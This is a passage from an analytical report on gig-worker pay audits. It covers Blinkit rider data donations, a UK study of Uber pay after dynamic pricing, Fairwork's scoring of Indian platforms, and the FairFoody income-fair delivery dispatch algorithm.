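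Riders who stayed had to send enough data before they got anything in return, because only then could the team analyse their earnings and hours and compare their earnings with the minimum wage. APC adds that workers could not see how sharing data would lead to collective action. That seems to have mattered to them, because the researchers found that riders responded better to a pitch about minimum wages, working hours and organising than to one about the lack of transparency in their pay data.

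Trust was weak too. Riders dropped out of the WhatsApp groups and ignored calls, and some struggled with the chatbot's menus. In response, the team collected data on each warehouse's incentives itself and shared findings with riders before asking them for anything.

Asking each rider for records only once might also work. Of the people who used the Shipt Calculator, 47% sent all their orders in a single day. Blinkit's app shows six months of past earnings, so one rider who had worked throughout could have supplied about 26 weekly records in an afternoon, more than the whole pilot collected. A researcher outside the store could take the screenshots and give the rider a summary on the spot.

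This would work less well on other platforms, since Instamart's app shows only one month of past earnings and BigBasket's shows two weeks. None of the three apps keeps the pay for each past order, so riders would have to record each order as they finish it. A one-off upload is also biased towards riders who have stayed for six months, possibly because they earned more than those who left.

### What 41 orders can support

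Riders reported the 41 orders between June and December 2025. On average, an order paid ₹48 for about 5 km and 20 minutes. Sekharan and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict pay from distance and time:

$$\text{pay in ₹} \approx 16.3 + 6.4 \times \text{km} - 0.01 \times \text{minutes}$$

The time term changes the pay for a 20-minute order by less than 30 paise, so it can be left out. A 2 km order then pays 16.3 + 12.8 = ₹29.1, or ₹14.6 per kilometre. A 10 km order pays 16.3 + 64 = ₹80.3, or about ₹8 per kilometre. Long orders pay less per kilometre because the fixed ₹16.3 is spread over a greater distance. The app decides which orders a rider is offered, so it also decides the rider's rate per kilometre.

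A linear fit using distance and time explains about 55% of the variation in pay, and its estimates are typically off by ₹16. Sekharan and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to factors that riders cannot see. They report that Blinkit's rates change several times a day with order size, weather and the number of riders available.

The ₹48 average is probably too high for a typical order. In the 23 weekly records, riders earned ₹2,537 in base pay for about 90 orders, or ₹28 per order. The line gives almost the same figure for an order of 2 km, the average Blinkit distance Goyal quoted when defending ten-minute delivery. Most likely, riders reported unusually long orders, perhaps because those orders annoyed them. If so, the rate per kilometre may be a fair estimate even though the average pay is not.

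The time spent on an order correlates with earnings in Sekharan and colleagues' data, although they conclude that it does not, because longer trips take more time and pay more. Their published figures imply a correlation of about 0.7 between distance and time, and about 0.5 between time and pay. Their fitted line tests only whether extra minutes bring extra pay when the distance stays the same.

With 41 orders, the estimate of how pay changes with time is imprecise. The 95% range for the time term runs from −₹0.66 to +₹0.63 per minute, so ten extra minutes could go with anything from ₹6.6 less to ₹6.3 more. The top of the range is only about a fifth of the ₹2.9 per minute that riders averaged on these orders. The data therefore fit the riders' complaint that they get little or nothing for delays, but can't settle it. A rider at the Zamrudpur store said some gated colonies lock their gates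 at night, which forces riders onto longer routes for the same payout.

Narrowing the range to ten paise either side would take about 1,700 orders, or a week's work for 19 riders at 90 orders each, if new orders resembled the old ones. More riders would be better, because orders from the same rider tend to be alike. An easier check would be to compare orders to gated and open addresses over equal distances.

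### Incentives inside the total

Incentives averaged ₹828 a week in the 23 weekly records and made up 23.5% of earnings. Weekly base pay varied widely, with a standard deviation of ₹2,182, nearly as large as its average. Part of this variation must come from mixing part-time and full-time riders, and differences between riders don't show how much one rider's pay changes from week to week. Measuring that volatility requires many weeks of records from the same rider, which the pilot tried to collect but could not.

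Sekharan and colleagues predicted total weekly earnings from incentives, hourly earnings and the number of orders. Each extra rupee of incentives was associated with about ₹1.80 more in total earnings, which they read as confirmation that incentives matter. But total earnings include incentives, so ₹1 of that increase is automatic. The remaining ₹0.80 is the estimated link between incentives and base pay, and its 95% range, −₹0.20 to +₹1.80, includes zero.

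The same problem affects their main finding, that incentives make up a smaller share of income when earnings per order are higher. They take this as statistical proof that platforms use incentives to control when, where and how much people work. The report also understates the effect, saying that the incentive share falls by 0.006% for each extra rupee per order. The share in the model runs from 0 to 1, so the coefficient of −0.0056 means a fall of 0.56 percentage points. A rider earning ₹10 more per order would have an incentive share 5.6 points lower.

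An effect of that size can appear even if the platform doesn't change incentives. Suppose a rider completes 90 orders at ₹28 each and earns ₹828 in incentives. Base pay is ₹2,520, and incentives are 24.7% of the total. If the platform cuts base pay to ₹24 per order and leaves the bonus alone, base pay falls to ₹2,160 and the incentive share rises to 27.7%. The share rises by about 0.75 percentage points for each rupee cut, which is more than the model's estimate.

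Platforms may well use incentives to steer riders. Bonuses that require riders to be logged in at lunch and dinner are better evidence of this than this regression, because their terms make their purpose plain. To test whether a platform swaps base pay for incentives, an auditor would record both rates at each store every day and check whether bonuses rise when base pay falls. The auditor could use the same records to test whether managers raise payouts for a few days after a strike and then cut them below the old level, as riders in Green Park told the researchers.

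### Uber drivers' records in the UK

The strongest audit of this type, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), used Uber's own data on 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers between 2016 and 2024. It examined what changed after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, starting in London in February 2023. Before then, Uber took a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. Under dynamic pricing, software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for every trip.

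The drivers obtained their records through Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds on them. They authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, to request the data for them. Getting platforms to comply often took complaints to regulators and legal representation.

Uber's reply for each driver typically came as 40 to 45 files. The researchers wrote software that cleaned the files on a laptop in the non-profit's office, and they removed names and disguised driver IDs before any data reached the university. The files had no trip number linking a fare to a payment, so the researchers matched the two by time and checked their reading of the data with drivers. They also let drivers shape the questions. At a workshop with 15 drivers, participants called pay per logged-in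 hour "the real line" on the graph.

Measuring pay per logged-in hour has legal backing in the UK, where the Supreme Court in 2021 upheld a tribunal's view that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available. Uber still pays only from when a driver accepts a trip until drop-off. Between 2020 and 2024, drivers averaged £29.46 per hour by Uber's count and £15.98 per logged-in hour, before fuel, insurance and other costs.

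| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per logged-in hour, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour of working time, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's revenue per hour of driving, after driver pay | £8.47 | £11.70 |

Pay fell by 14% per logged-in hour but only 3% per hour of working time, so most of the loss came from longer waits, which Uber's measure leaves out. Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, which supports the company's public statements. But Uber took a larger share of the fare on expensive trips, so its revenue per hour rose by 38%. That comparison skips the year just before the change because the data don't include what passengers paid from February 2022 onward.

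Averages across all drivers can also mislead when new drivers keep joining. Drivers who joined after the change had higher hourly pay, which raised the overall average. Binns and colleagues therefore followed 114 drivers who had worked throughout the year before the change and the year after it. These drivers' pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 per logged-in hour, and 93 of them were worse off.

The finding that pay became unpredictable is less secure. The researchers trained models on one year's trips and tested them on a later year's. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative score is worse. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023. The researchers attribute this drop to dynamic pricing. But a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023, which is hard to explain if the new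 pricing had ended all the old pay patterns. Changes in what Uber's data fields recorded, like the one that affected recorded fares in 2022, could produce the same drop.

The study cannot prove that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because more drivers were joining and demand was shifting at the same time. The 258 drivers are a small share of the roughly 100,000 in the UK. They came through a campaigning organisation, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most drivers. They were also somewhat younger than London's private-hire drivers as a whole.

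### What an Indian audit of that strength would need

An app shows only what the platform chooses to display, so screenshots won't be enough. Indian data-access rights would have to cover full order-level records in machine-readable form. Riders would also need an organisation that can make requests in bulk, store the replies safely and go to court when a company refuses.

The request should cover log-in and log-out times, every offer (including refused ones), the distance paid for and the distance ridden, the store, what the customer paid, and separate entries for base pay, incentives and deductions. Riders would have to supply their fuel and vehicle costs. An auditor could then test company claims about pay. For example, NDTV's *They Earned Rs 102 Per Hour In 2025* reports Goyal's claim that Zomato's delivery workers earned an average of ₹102 an hour in 2025, up from ₹92 the year before.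 In the UK, the choice of which hours to count nearly halved the hourly figure.

Because turnover is high, an Indian study could not rely on a few hundred people staying for years. It would need a large group at the start so that enough remain after a pay change, and it should ask for the records of riders who have left. Recruiting at randomly selected stores and shifts would reduce the bias towards union members and aggrieved riders.

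Quick commerce has one advantage over the UK case. If a platform changes incentives at some warehouses before others, the auditor can compare riders at the two groups of warehouses over the same weeks, and a citywide drop in demand would affect both groups. The store-level incentive data that the GigSaathi team began to collect would provide the dates of the changes.

Some of this work would be unnecessary if apps showed workers more about their pay. Kumar and Narayanan propose in-app pay breakdowns and independent audits. In Colorado, a law passed in 2024 requires ride-hailing companies to show drivers, after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. Organisers told Calacci and colleagues that the drivers' data had helped them negotiate the law, although the researchers could not trace any specific wording to their figures. The organisers said that individual trips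 on which Uber kept 80% or more of the fare were especially useful in the negotiations. Auditors who want to influence rules should report such extremes alongside the averages and say how rare they are.

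## Scoring platforms with the Fairwork principles

Fairwork, a research project run from the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, rates platforms without the order-level records needed for a pay audit. Its teams have scored platforms in 38 countries. In India, researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology Bangalore scored large platforms out of ten every year from 2019 to 2024.

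### How a platform earns a point

Fairwork has five principles: fair pay, fair conditions, fair contracts, fair management and fair representation. Each principle is worth two points, and a platform can earn the second only if it has earned the first. A platform must meet all of a point's conditions to earn it.

For its latest Indian ratings, Fairwork (2024) examined the platforms' contracts, policies and apps, and interviewed 440 workers, 40 from each of 11 platforms, in Bengaluru, Chennai, Delhi, Kochi and Thiruvananthapuram. It found the workers by using the services and through personal contacts, so that companies could not choose or punish them. It also invited each platform's managers to submit evidence. When managers decline, Fairwork scores the platform on the documents and interviews alone.

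The Indian team proposes the scores, Fairwork researchers from other countries score the same evidence separately, and the two groups then agree on a result. Platforms may send further evidence for any point they missed. No similar opportunity for workers or unions appears in the published procedure.

### The tests for pay and management

To earn the first pay point, a platform must pay workers in full and on time. Workers must also earn at least the local minimum wage for their active hours, after costs such as fuel, repairs, tolls and vehicle insurance. Active hours include unpaid time that the work requires, such as compulsory training and time spent "waiting or travelling between jobs". For the second pay point, the platform must ensure a living wage, which is enough for a basic but decent life.

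The case of a 54-year-old Swiggy rider in Thiruvananthapuram, interviewed by Fairwork, shows how much these definitions matter. He works 14 hours a day, earns about ₹1,000 from orders and incentives, and spends ₹350 of it on fuel. That is ₹71 an hour before fuel, slightly more than the local minimum of ₹67.04 for delivery workers, and ₹46 an hour after fuel, well below it. But the remaining ₹650 would equal the minimum wage if only 9.7 of his 14 hours counted as active. Whether his pay after fuel meets the minimum therefore depends on whether idle time between orders counts. Fairwork's wording appears to include idle time, but its examples are waiting at restaurants, travelling between jobs and training, so a platform could argue that other idle time is excluded.

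A platform can prove that it meets a pay test by supplying summary statistics on payments and costs, or by showing a documented policy that guarantees the wage. Only the statistics would show what workers earned, since a policy is a promise by the company.

The first management point covers decisions about individual workers and has four conditions:

1. Workers can easily reach a human representative of the platform, who replies within a reasonable time.
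2. Workers can effectively appeal low ratings, missing pay, deactivations and other penalties, and the contract and the app both explain how.
3. Workers who have lost access to the app can still appeal.
4. The platform does not disadvantage workers for raising concerns or appealing.

A footnote adds that workers should be able to take an automated decision to a person.

The second management point is for equal treatment. The platform needs an effective anti-discrimination policy, practical measures such as accommodation for pregnancy or disability, and ways to limit discrimination by customers. Where a group such as women is heavily under-represented, the platform must look for barriers and remove them. If an algorithm allocates work or sets pay, it must be transparent and must not produce inequitable outcomes for disadvantaged groups.

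That condition leaves out most of dispatch's effects on income. A platform could produce an income gap like the one Gupta and colleagues found between the west and east of a city and still pass, if riders on the two sides did not differ in caste, gender, religion or other forms of disadvantage. A slowdown near the bonus target would also pass if it affected all riders alike.

To earn the second contracts point in the 2024 ratings, a platform with dynamic pricing had to document for its workers the data and calculations behind their pay. Fairwork reports that the successful platforms named the relevant variables in their contracts. A rider who knows that distance and demand affect pay still can't check the payment for a particular order without knowing how much weight each one carries.

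Fairwork's *Location-based Platform Work Principles* (2024) strengthened this test from 15 October 2024, a week after the latest Indian ratings were published. The test now covers any algorithm that allocates jobs or sets pricing, bonuses or ratings, and workers must be able to understand the explanation of the algorithm. Read literally, it would require a platform to publish its dispatch calculations. Fairwork has not yet published scores for any Indian platform under this version.

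### The Indian scores

The table shows the points each platform earned under each principle in 2024, its 2024 total, and the 2023 total that Fairwork (2023) reported. A platform can earn the second point under a principle only if it has earned the first, so a 1 always means the first point.

| Platform | Pay | Conditions | Contracts | Management | Representation | 2024 total | 2023 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
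| BigBasket | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Swiggy | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Urban Company | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Zomato | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| BluSmart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Zepto | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Flex | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipkart | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Uber | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ola | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
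| Porter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dunzo | – | – | – | – | – | not scored | 1 |

BluSmart was a ride-hailing company that owned its electric cars and leased them to drivers. Porter moves goods. Dunzo was a delivery company, and Fairwork dropped it in 2024 after failing to find enough of Dunzo's workers to interview.

No Indian platform has earned the living-wage point since at least 2020, and none has ever earned either of the two points for representation. To earn the first representation point, a platform must state in writing that it is willing to recognise and bargain with an independent workers' body. As a result, no Indian platform in those years could score more than seven out of ten.

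The platforms' share of available points rose from 25% in 2022 (30 of 120) to 31% in 2023 (37 of 120) and 33% in 2024 (36 of 110), mostly because Fairwork changed which platforms it scored. In 2023 BluSmart, with 5 points, replaced the online pharmacy PharmEasy, which had scored 0. The other eleven platforms rose only from 30 points to 32 in total. The eleven platforms scored in both 2023 and 2024 had a total of 36 points each year, because Swiggy, Urban Company and Zomato each gained one while Flipkart lost two and Uber lost one.

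The 2024 scores rest on evidence from January to August of that year and were valid until October 2025. In August 2026 the newest item on Fairwork's India page dated from October 2024, and there was no sign of a 2025 or 2026 Indian edition, so Indian scores quoted in late 2026 rely on evidence about two years old. Fairwork has continued to rate platforms elsewhere, and its *Scoring Justice in the Gig Economy* (2025) covered 13 in the United States.

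### Urban Company, point by point

Urban Company makes a useful worked example because workers' accounts from outside Fairwork are available to set beside its score.

| Point | Result in 2024 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, first | Earned | Public policy guaranteeing the hourly minimum wage after costs |
| Pay, second | Missed | Too little evidence that workers earn a living wage |
| Conditions, first | Earned | Safety equipment, regular training and emergency support |
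| Conditions, second | Earned | Free accident insurance, payments for income lost to illness, no loss of standing after a break taken with notice |
| Contracts, first | Earned | Clear contracts in several languages and a data-protection policy |
| Contracts, second | Missed | Held in 2023; Fairwork does not say which condition the company failed |
| Management, first | Earned | Access to a person and appeals, including for blocked workers |
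| Management, second | Earned | Anti-discrimination measures and regular external audits for bias |
| Representation, first | Missed | No evidence of willingness to recognise a workers' body |
| Representation, second | Missed | Depends on the first |

The total is 6. The two pay results show that Fairwork does not accept every written promise. In 2023, Urban Company publicly committed to paying a living wage, but it did not earn the point that year or the next. A documented policy could have been enough under the wording of the test, so the scorers evidently wanted more.

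The first management point was new in 2024. In 2023 Urban Company had promised to investigate complaints before removing a worker and to replace subjective feedback tags with specific ones. It also planned to exclude unjustified low ratings and to average each worker's last 150 jobs. Averaging over more jobs limits the damage from one angry customer. A one-star rating among 149 fives gives an average of 4.97, compared with 4.8 among 19 fives. But the bad rating also stays in the average for another 149 jobs.

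Sanjay and colleagues began their interviews in November 2024, a month after Fairwork published the score. Urban Company workers still told them about losing sofa-cleaning jobs after a complaint and about the "Professional not reachable" tag. If these accounts are accurate, the company broke the fourth condition of the first management point at least once, and at least one vague tag remained after the reform. Even a few such accounts are reason for an auditor to recheck a point with workers after Fairwork awards it.

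### What platforms changed while Fairwork was scoring them

Fairwork lists the changes that platforms agreed to make in consultation with it. In 2023 these included:

- **Pay:** BigBasket redesigned its app to show workers their minimum payout and the costs it would reimburse. Urban Company agreed to hire an outside auditor to look for failures in its earnings guarantee.
- **Contracts:** BigBasket, BluSmart, Urban Company and Zepto agreed to compensate workers for losses caused by app failures.
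- **Work allocation:** BluSmart published its allocation parameters in the app in three languages. BluSmart and Swiggy commissioned their first external audits of how they allocate work.

In 2024 BluSmart introduced free accident insurance and Amazon adopted a policy against retaliation. Swiggy agreed to compensate riders for app failures, and Zepto and Zomato introduced regular external audits of their algorithms.

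Some of these changes earned points. In 2024, Swiggy gained the second contracts point and Zomato the second management point. Zepto got no point for its audits because the second management point requires the first, and Zepto had not met the first test, on appeals and access to a person. This rule sensibly puts basics first, but it also means that a company can have its algorithm audited without any effect on its score.

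The best evidence that Fairwork influenced the platforms is that their changes match its scoring criteria. Five platforms adopted compensation for app outages in time to earn a point for sharing liability more fairly. General concern about gig work would probably not have led several competitors to the same narrow clause.

The evidence that Fairwork's scoring caused a change is weaker when workers were already demanding that change. Urban Company's beauticians protested against blocked IDs in the same year that the company promised to investigate complaints before removing workers, and Fairwork notes that worker groups had asked for the new feedback tags. Fairwork attributes platforms' changes to several causes, including its interviews, the practices of platforms in other countries, and economic and social pressure. There is also no comparison group. A better test would date each new clause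 and check whether platforms that Fairwork did not score, such as Blinkit, adopted the same clauses at the same time.

Fairwork also hopes its scores will affect where customers spend their money. In its 2023 survey of 963 consumers, 93% of those in the large cities said they would be more likely to use a platform certified as treating workers fairly. People often say this in surveys, and this one did not measure whether they changed apps. Outside India, Fairwork credits its scoring with 14 changes in 2023 at Creative Words, an online translation platform. This is Fairwork's own account, although a list of specific changes is easier to check than a general claim of influence.

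Someone also needs to check whether platforms keep their promises. In 2024 Swiggy said it would soon ensure that all of its roughly 400,000 riders earned the minimum wage after costs. Fairwork reported the promise but didn't award a point, because it wanted to see the policy in practice. There are no later Indian scores to show whether Swiggy kept its promise.

### Where the scores can mislead

A score mostly records policies and documented procedures. Fairwork's answer is that it uses worker interviews to check what companies claim, and it holds back points for policies that platforms have only announced. This is a real safeguard, but Fairwork acknowledges that the interviews can reveal a problem without showing how often it happens. They may also miss rare problems altogether. If a share *p* of a platform's workers has had a problem, the chance that a random sample of 40 includes at least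 one of them is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{40}$$

A random sample of 40 workers has an 87% chance of including at least one person affected by a problem that affects 5% of workers, but only a 33% chance if the problem affects 1%. Fairwork's sample is not random, and it leaves out some of the people most likely to have been harmed. Interviewees must have worked for the platform for at least three months, which excludes anyone who quit or was blocked before then. Researchers who find workers by ordering a delivery or a ride also won't meet those locked out of the app, though they may reach some through personal contacts.

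The gap between policy and practice may be wide for safety. Seven of the eleven platforms earned a point in 2024 that requires safety training, but most workers in the 2026 Janpahal survey reported by Business Standard said they had received none. Only 7.5% described their training or support as comprehensive, according to Deshmukh, and more than 80% of those who had claimed on accident insurance found the process difficult. The survey pools workers from many platforms and dates from two years after the scores, so it does not prove that any point was wrong, but it gives auditors a good reason to ask workers whether they have ever used the policies that earned points.

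For most purposes, a platform's individual points are more useful than its total. Four platforms scored 6 in 2024, but only BigBasket and Urban Company guaranteed the minimum wage. A rider would probably not value a minimum-wage guarantee and a second contracts point equally, yet each adds one to the total. Thresholds also hide differences in degree. The pay test treats a platform that misses the minimum wage by ₹1 an hour the same as one that misses it by ₹30.

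Access to companies affects scores too. The seven platforms whose managers gave evidence in 2024 averaged 5 points, and the four that gave none, Flipkart, Ola, Porter and Uber, averaged 0.25. Platforms that take part probably both treat workers better and do better at proving what they do. Taking part did not guarantee a good score, though. Dunzo and Uber took part in 2023 and earned only 1 point each, and Uber earned none in 2024, when it gave no evidence.

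For this reason, Fairwork says a missing point means only that its team could not find evidence that the platform meets the standard, not necessarily that the platform fails it. Some evidence does support Ola's zero. A driver in Chennai told the interviewers that he used to be able to phone the company, but now he types his problem into the app and gets the same automated answer every time. Without accounts like this, a score of zero is not enough to conclude that a platform treats workers badly.

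Readers cannot check the evidence that platforms supplied, because non-disclosure agreements require Fairwork to paraphrase it. Its reports also do not name the firms that audited the allocation systems or give their findings. Fairwork revises its criteria and, according to its account of the scoring framework, allows countries to apply them differently, so comparisons across years and countries need care.

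The scores do not cover some changes in working life. Richard Heeks, who has reviewed scores for Fairwork, explained in *Fairwork vis-à-vis ILO Decent Work Standards* (2021) that interviewers ask about flexibility and job security but that the principles do not score them. Since then, many Indian platforms have moved from letting workers log in at any time to making them book slots. A food-delivery worker in Delhi told the Fairwork team that he gets no orders if he logs in without a slot. A driver in the same city said that his shortest available slot is 8 hours. Neither rule alone would lower a platform's score.

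The scores reflect some of the harm that slots cause. A logistics worker in Delhi said that his platform expects 70 hours a week and an 85% acceptance rate. Workers who fall short can accept orders only after a delay of 10 to 20 seconds, and by then someone else has usually taken them. He faced this delay after visiting his village, which made it harder to get back to 85%. A ride-hailing driver who missed his booked slots because of a family emergency lost access to premium slots and paid a ₹450 penalty. The second point for fair conditions requires platforms to protect workers' standing after such absences, and no logistics or ride-hailing platform earned it in 2024.

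### Adding a test of the algorithm

Fairwork's principles cover which limits an aligned manager must respect and who can correct it, but they barely address the third question, what it maximises. Testing the software could cover that question and also provide firmer evidence for several of Fairwork's existing points.

**Pay.** The scorer would ask for every worker's earnings per logged-in hour after costs and report the share who fall below the minimum wage in each city, instead of accepting a policy as evidence. This would distinguish a platform where 2% of workers earn less than the minimum from one where 40% do. The scorer would check the company's figures against records donated by workers.

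An auditor could replay an hour of real orders through the dispatch software, then run it again with one fact about one rider changed. For example, if a rider earns a bonus at 60 trips and gets fewer offers with 59 completed than with 39, the software is responding to the bonus. The same method would show the effect of a rider's tier, a recent absence or repeated refusals. The auditor would also need to check that the unaltered replay reproduces the offers riders actually received, since a company could otherwise supply a fairer version of the software than the one it uses.

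An audit for bias can pass a system that excludes people before it allocates any work. A woman who delivered food in Bengaluru in 2020 told Fairwork that her platform logged all women out at 6 pm, citing safety. An audit comparing orders per logged-in hour could find that women and men did equally well, because it would leave out the hours when women were logged out. The scorer should also compare weekly earnings and access to dinner-time bonuses, and ask women whether they would choose the restriction.

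A yearly score can become outdated because a platform can change its dispatch weights at any time. Platforms would need to log significant changes, rerun the tests after each one, and send the results to the scorer.

Platforms will object that this exposes trade secrets, but several already hire outside auditors to examine work allocation, and Fairwork already works under non-disclosure agreements, so the main new demand would be to publish the results. The Fairwork AI Principles also offer a precedent for giving explanations more weight, since they score data management, explanations and appeals as a separate point.

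Interviews would still be necessary, because a replay can show that the software passed over a rider but not whether anyone answered when the rider called to ask why.

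## Sharing income more evenly through order assignment

A platform that wants dispatch to take account of workers' income has to define that income and decide how much longer customers may wait. In 2022 Gupta and colleagues published FairFoody, which they describe as the first food-delivery dispatch method to treat fair pay as a goal. They do not name the platform that supplied their orders, but their three cities have the same numbers of restaurants, riders and orders as those in a Swiggy dataset. An earlier IIT Delhi team used that dataset to build a dispatch method that optimises only speed.

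### The ordinary objective

The earlier method is FoodMatch, which Joshi, Singh and colleagues (2020) developed with two Swiggy employees in *Batching and Matching for Food Delivery in Dynamic Road Networks*. Gupta and colleagues used it as their baseline for dispatch that considers only speed. It minimises extra delivery time, which is how much longer an order is expected to take than the fastest possible delivery, where a rider is already at the restaurant when the food is ready. In the earlier example, the fastest possible delivery takes 18 minutes, so a rider who delivers in 21 adds 3 minutes. The software counts an order it cannot assign as a two-hour delay.

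FoodMatch assigns orders in batches, because picking the best rider for one order can leave only a poor match for the next. In Joshi and colleagues' example with three orders and three riders, repeatedly taking the best remaining pair adds 6 minutes of delay in total, while choosing all the pairs together adds 5. On Swiggy's orders, FoodMatch cut extra delivery time by about 30% compared with choosing pairs one at a time.

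A test of FoodMatch helps explain why so many riders sit idle. When Joshi and colleagues removed riders at random, extra delivery time hardly changed until fewer than about 40% remained. They saw this as a chance to use fewer riders. The result also means that software can keep deliveries fast while giving most of the work to a minority of riders.

### Whose income should be equal to whose

Gupta and colleagues compare three principles from the philosophy of distributive justice:

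- **Strict egalitarianism** gives every rider the same income, so someone who logs in for an hour earns as much as someone who logs in for ten.
- **The difference principle**, from John Rawls, allows inequality only where it benefits the worst-off. In dispatch, the next order would go to whoever has earned least, again regardless of hours.
- **Proportional equality** makes income proportional to hours. The researchers derive it from Ronald Dworkin's argument that a just system removes inequality due to luck but keeps inequality due to choice and effort.

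They adopt proportional equality, so they measure income per logged-in minute, using the earlier rates of 1 unit per minute of riding and 0.8 per minute of waiting at a restaurant.

FairFoody's objective is to minimize the gap between the highest and lowest values of this measure. To protect customers, it assigns an order only to riders whose distance from the restaurant is at most a set multiple of the nearest rider's. If the multiple is 2 and the nearest rider is 3 minutes away, riders up to 6 minutes away are eligible. This reverses the usual arrangement by making riders' income the objective and speed the limit.

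A platform can also introduce the method gradually by raising the multiple. At a value just above 1, almost every order goes to the nearest rider, as before, and each increase gives the software more freedom to even out incomes. In quick commerce, when riders are waiting outside the dark store, the nearest distance is close to zero, so any multiple of it is too, and only riders at the store are eligible. FairFoody could then share orders fairly among the riders at one store but could not correct differences between stores.

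### How FairFoody assigns an order

FairFoody repeats the same procedure every three minutes:

1. It collects all the orders that have no rider yet.
2. If there are more than 0.8 orders per available rider, it combines orders into clusters that one rider can carry. It starts with the combinations that delay customers least, and stops when there are 0.8 clusters per rider or when the added delay becomes too long.
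3. For each cluster and each rider within the distance limit, it calculates a weight. The weight is the rider's income per logged-in minute after delivering the cluster, minus the lowest current income of any rider. Riders beyond the limit get a prohibitively high weight.
4. It chooses the set of pairings with the smallest total weight, using a standard technique called minimum-weight matching.

A low weight means the rider's average would still be low after the delivery, so orders tend to go to riders who have earned the least for their time.

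Take two riders who have each been logged in for 25 minutes. The near rider has averaged 0.7 per minute and the far rider 0.3. The near one would earn 20 for a 20-minute delivery. The far one would earn 24 for 24 minutes, because the ride to the restaurant is longer. Their new averages would be

$$\text{near: } \frac{25 \times 0.7 + 20}{25 + 20} = 0.83 \qquad \text{far: } \frac{25 \times 0.3 + 24}{25 + 24} = 0.64$$

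The software subtracts the same minimum from both, which doesn't change their ranking, so the far rider gets the job. If the near rider receives nothing else in those 24 minutes, their average falls to 17.5 ÷ 49 = 0.36, and they will be well placed to get the next order.

In this example the customer waits four minutes longer and the platform pays 24 for a delivery that would have cost 20. Often the customer has no extra wait, because meals in the three cities took 8 to 10 minutes to cook on average, long enough for a rider 7 minutes away to arrive before the food was ready.

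Under this formula, a rider who has just logged in can rank last for an order. If the newcomer received a 20-minute order at once, their average would be 20 ÷ 20 = 1.0, higher than that of either rider above. If the order came after 20 idle minutes instead, the average would be 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5, and the newcomer would rank first. This is why the method serves occasional riders less well than full-timers.

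Anyone implementing the method should check the denominator, because the formula printed in the paper divides by the time since the start of the simulation, while the paper's example divides by the rider's logged-in time, which matches the stated principle. Under the printed formula, a newcomer who logs in 100 minutes after the start would score 20 ÷ 120 = 0.17 and come first in the queue instead of last.

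### Why no method can promise the smallest gap

Gupta and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee an income gap within any fixed factor of the smallest possible one, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Their proof uses two riders and a list of trips with known fees. Dividing the trips so that both riders earn exactly the same is a version of the subset-sum problem, which no known method solves quickly for every list. A fast algorithm that always came within, say, twice the smallest possible gap would solve it quickly, because whenever an equal division exists, the smallest gap is zero, and twice zero is zero.

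The result concerns the hardest possible cases. Real cities have thousands of small orders, which are much easier to divide than a short list of awkward fees. In practice, the result means FairFoody is a rule of thumb, and the only way to learn how well it works is to test it against other methods on real orders.

### Six days of orders in three cities

Gupta and colleagues ran FoodMatch and FairFoody on the same six days of orders. The Gini coefficients are for income per logged-in time, and the last three columns show how many orders riders delivered over the six days.

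| City and method | Gini | Average delivery time (minutes) | Orders, 25th percentile | Orders, median | Orders, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, FoodMatch | 0.518 | 15.2 | 13 | 29 | 205 |
| A, FairFoody | 0.035 | 15.4 | 38 | 51.5 | 88 |
| B, FoodMatch | 0.512 | 15.4 | 12 | 33 | 264 |
| B, FairFoody | 0.047 | 15.5 | 31 | 61 | 115 |
| C, FoodMatch | 0.562 | 16.0 | 13 | 31 | 250 |
| C, FairFoody | 0.035 | 16.2 | 44 | 64 | 95 |

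In City A, the Gini fell from 0.518 to 0.035 while the average delivery took 12 seconds longer. The share of orders that missed the 45-minute promise rose only from 0.32% to 0.33%. FairFoody was also fast enough for live use. In City B, the busiest of the three, it needed 14 seconds for each three-minute batch, a third of the time FoodMatch took.

FairFoody works by spreading riders over more of the city. The researchers compared where the best-paid and worst-paid quarters of riders were when they received orders, on a scale from 0 (the same places) to 1 (no overlap). In City A the difference fell from 0.54 to 0.23.

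The Gini can be very low even when a few riders are badly paid. In City C, the gap between the highest and lowest earners fell from 59.1 to 33.5. These figures appear to be pay per logged-in hour, which has a maximum of 60, or one unit for every minute of riding. If so, the lowest earner still made 33.5 units an hour less than the highest, although the Gini was only 0.035. A platform that reports a Gini should therefore also report what its lowest-paid riders earn.

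Income was shared less evenly in two further tests. When Gupta and colleagues made 30% of road segments take 50% longer than the software expected, the Gini in City A rose to 0.08, still far below FoodMatch's. It also rose as they added riders, because the same orders were split among more people. A platform that keeps recruiting would undo some of the gain in equality, and riders' average hourly income would also fall.

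### Who loses

FairFoody mostly redistributes a fixed number of orders, so the riders who had the most get fewer. On each of the six days, between 71% and 79% of riders earned more under FairFoody, and roughly the top quarter earned less. In City A, a rider at the 95th percentile went from 205 orders to 88, a fall of 57%.

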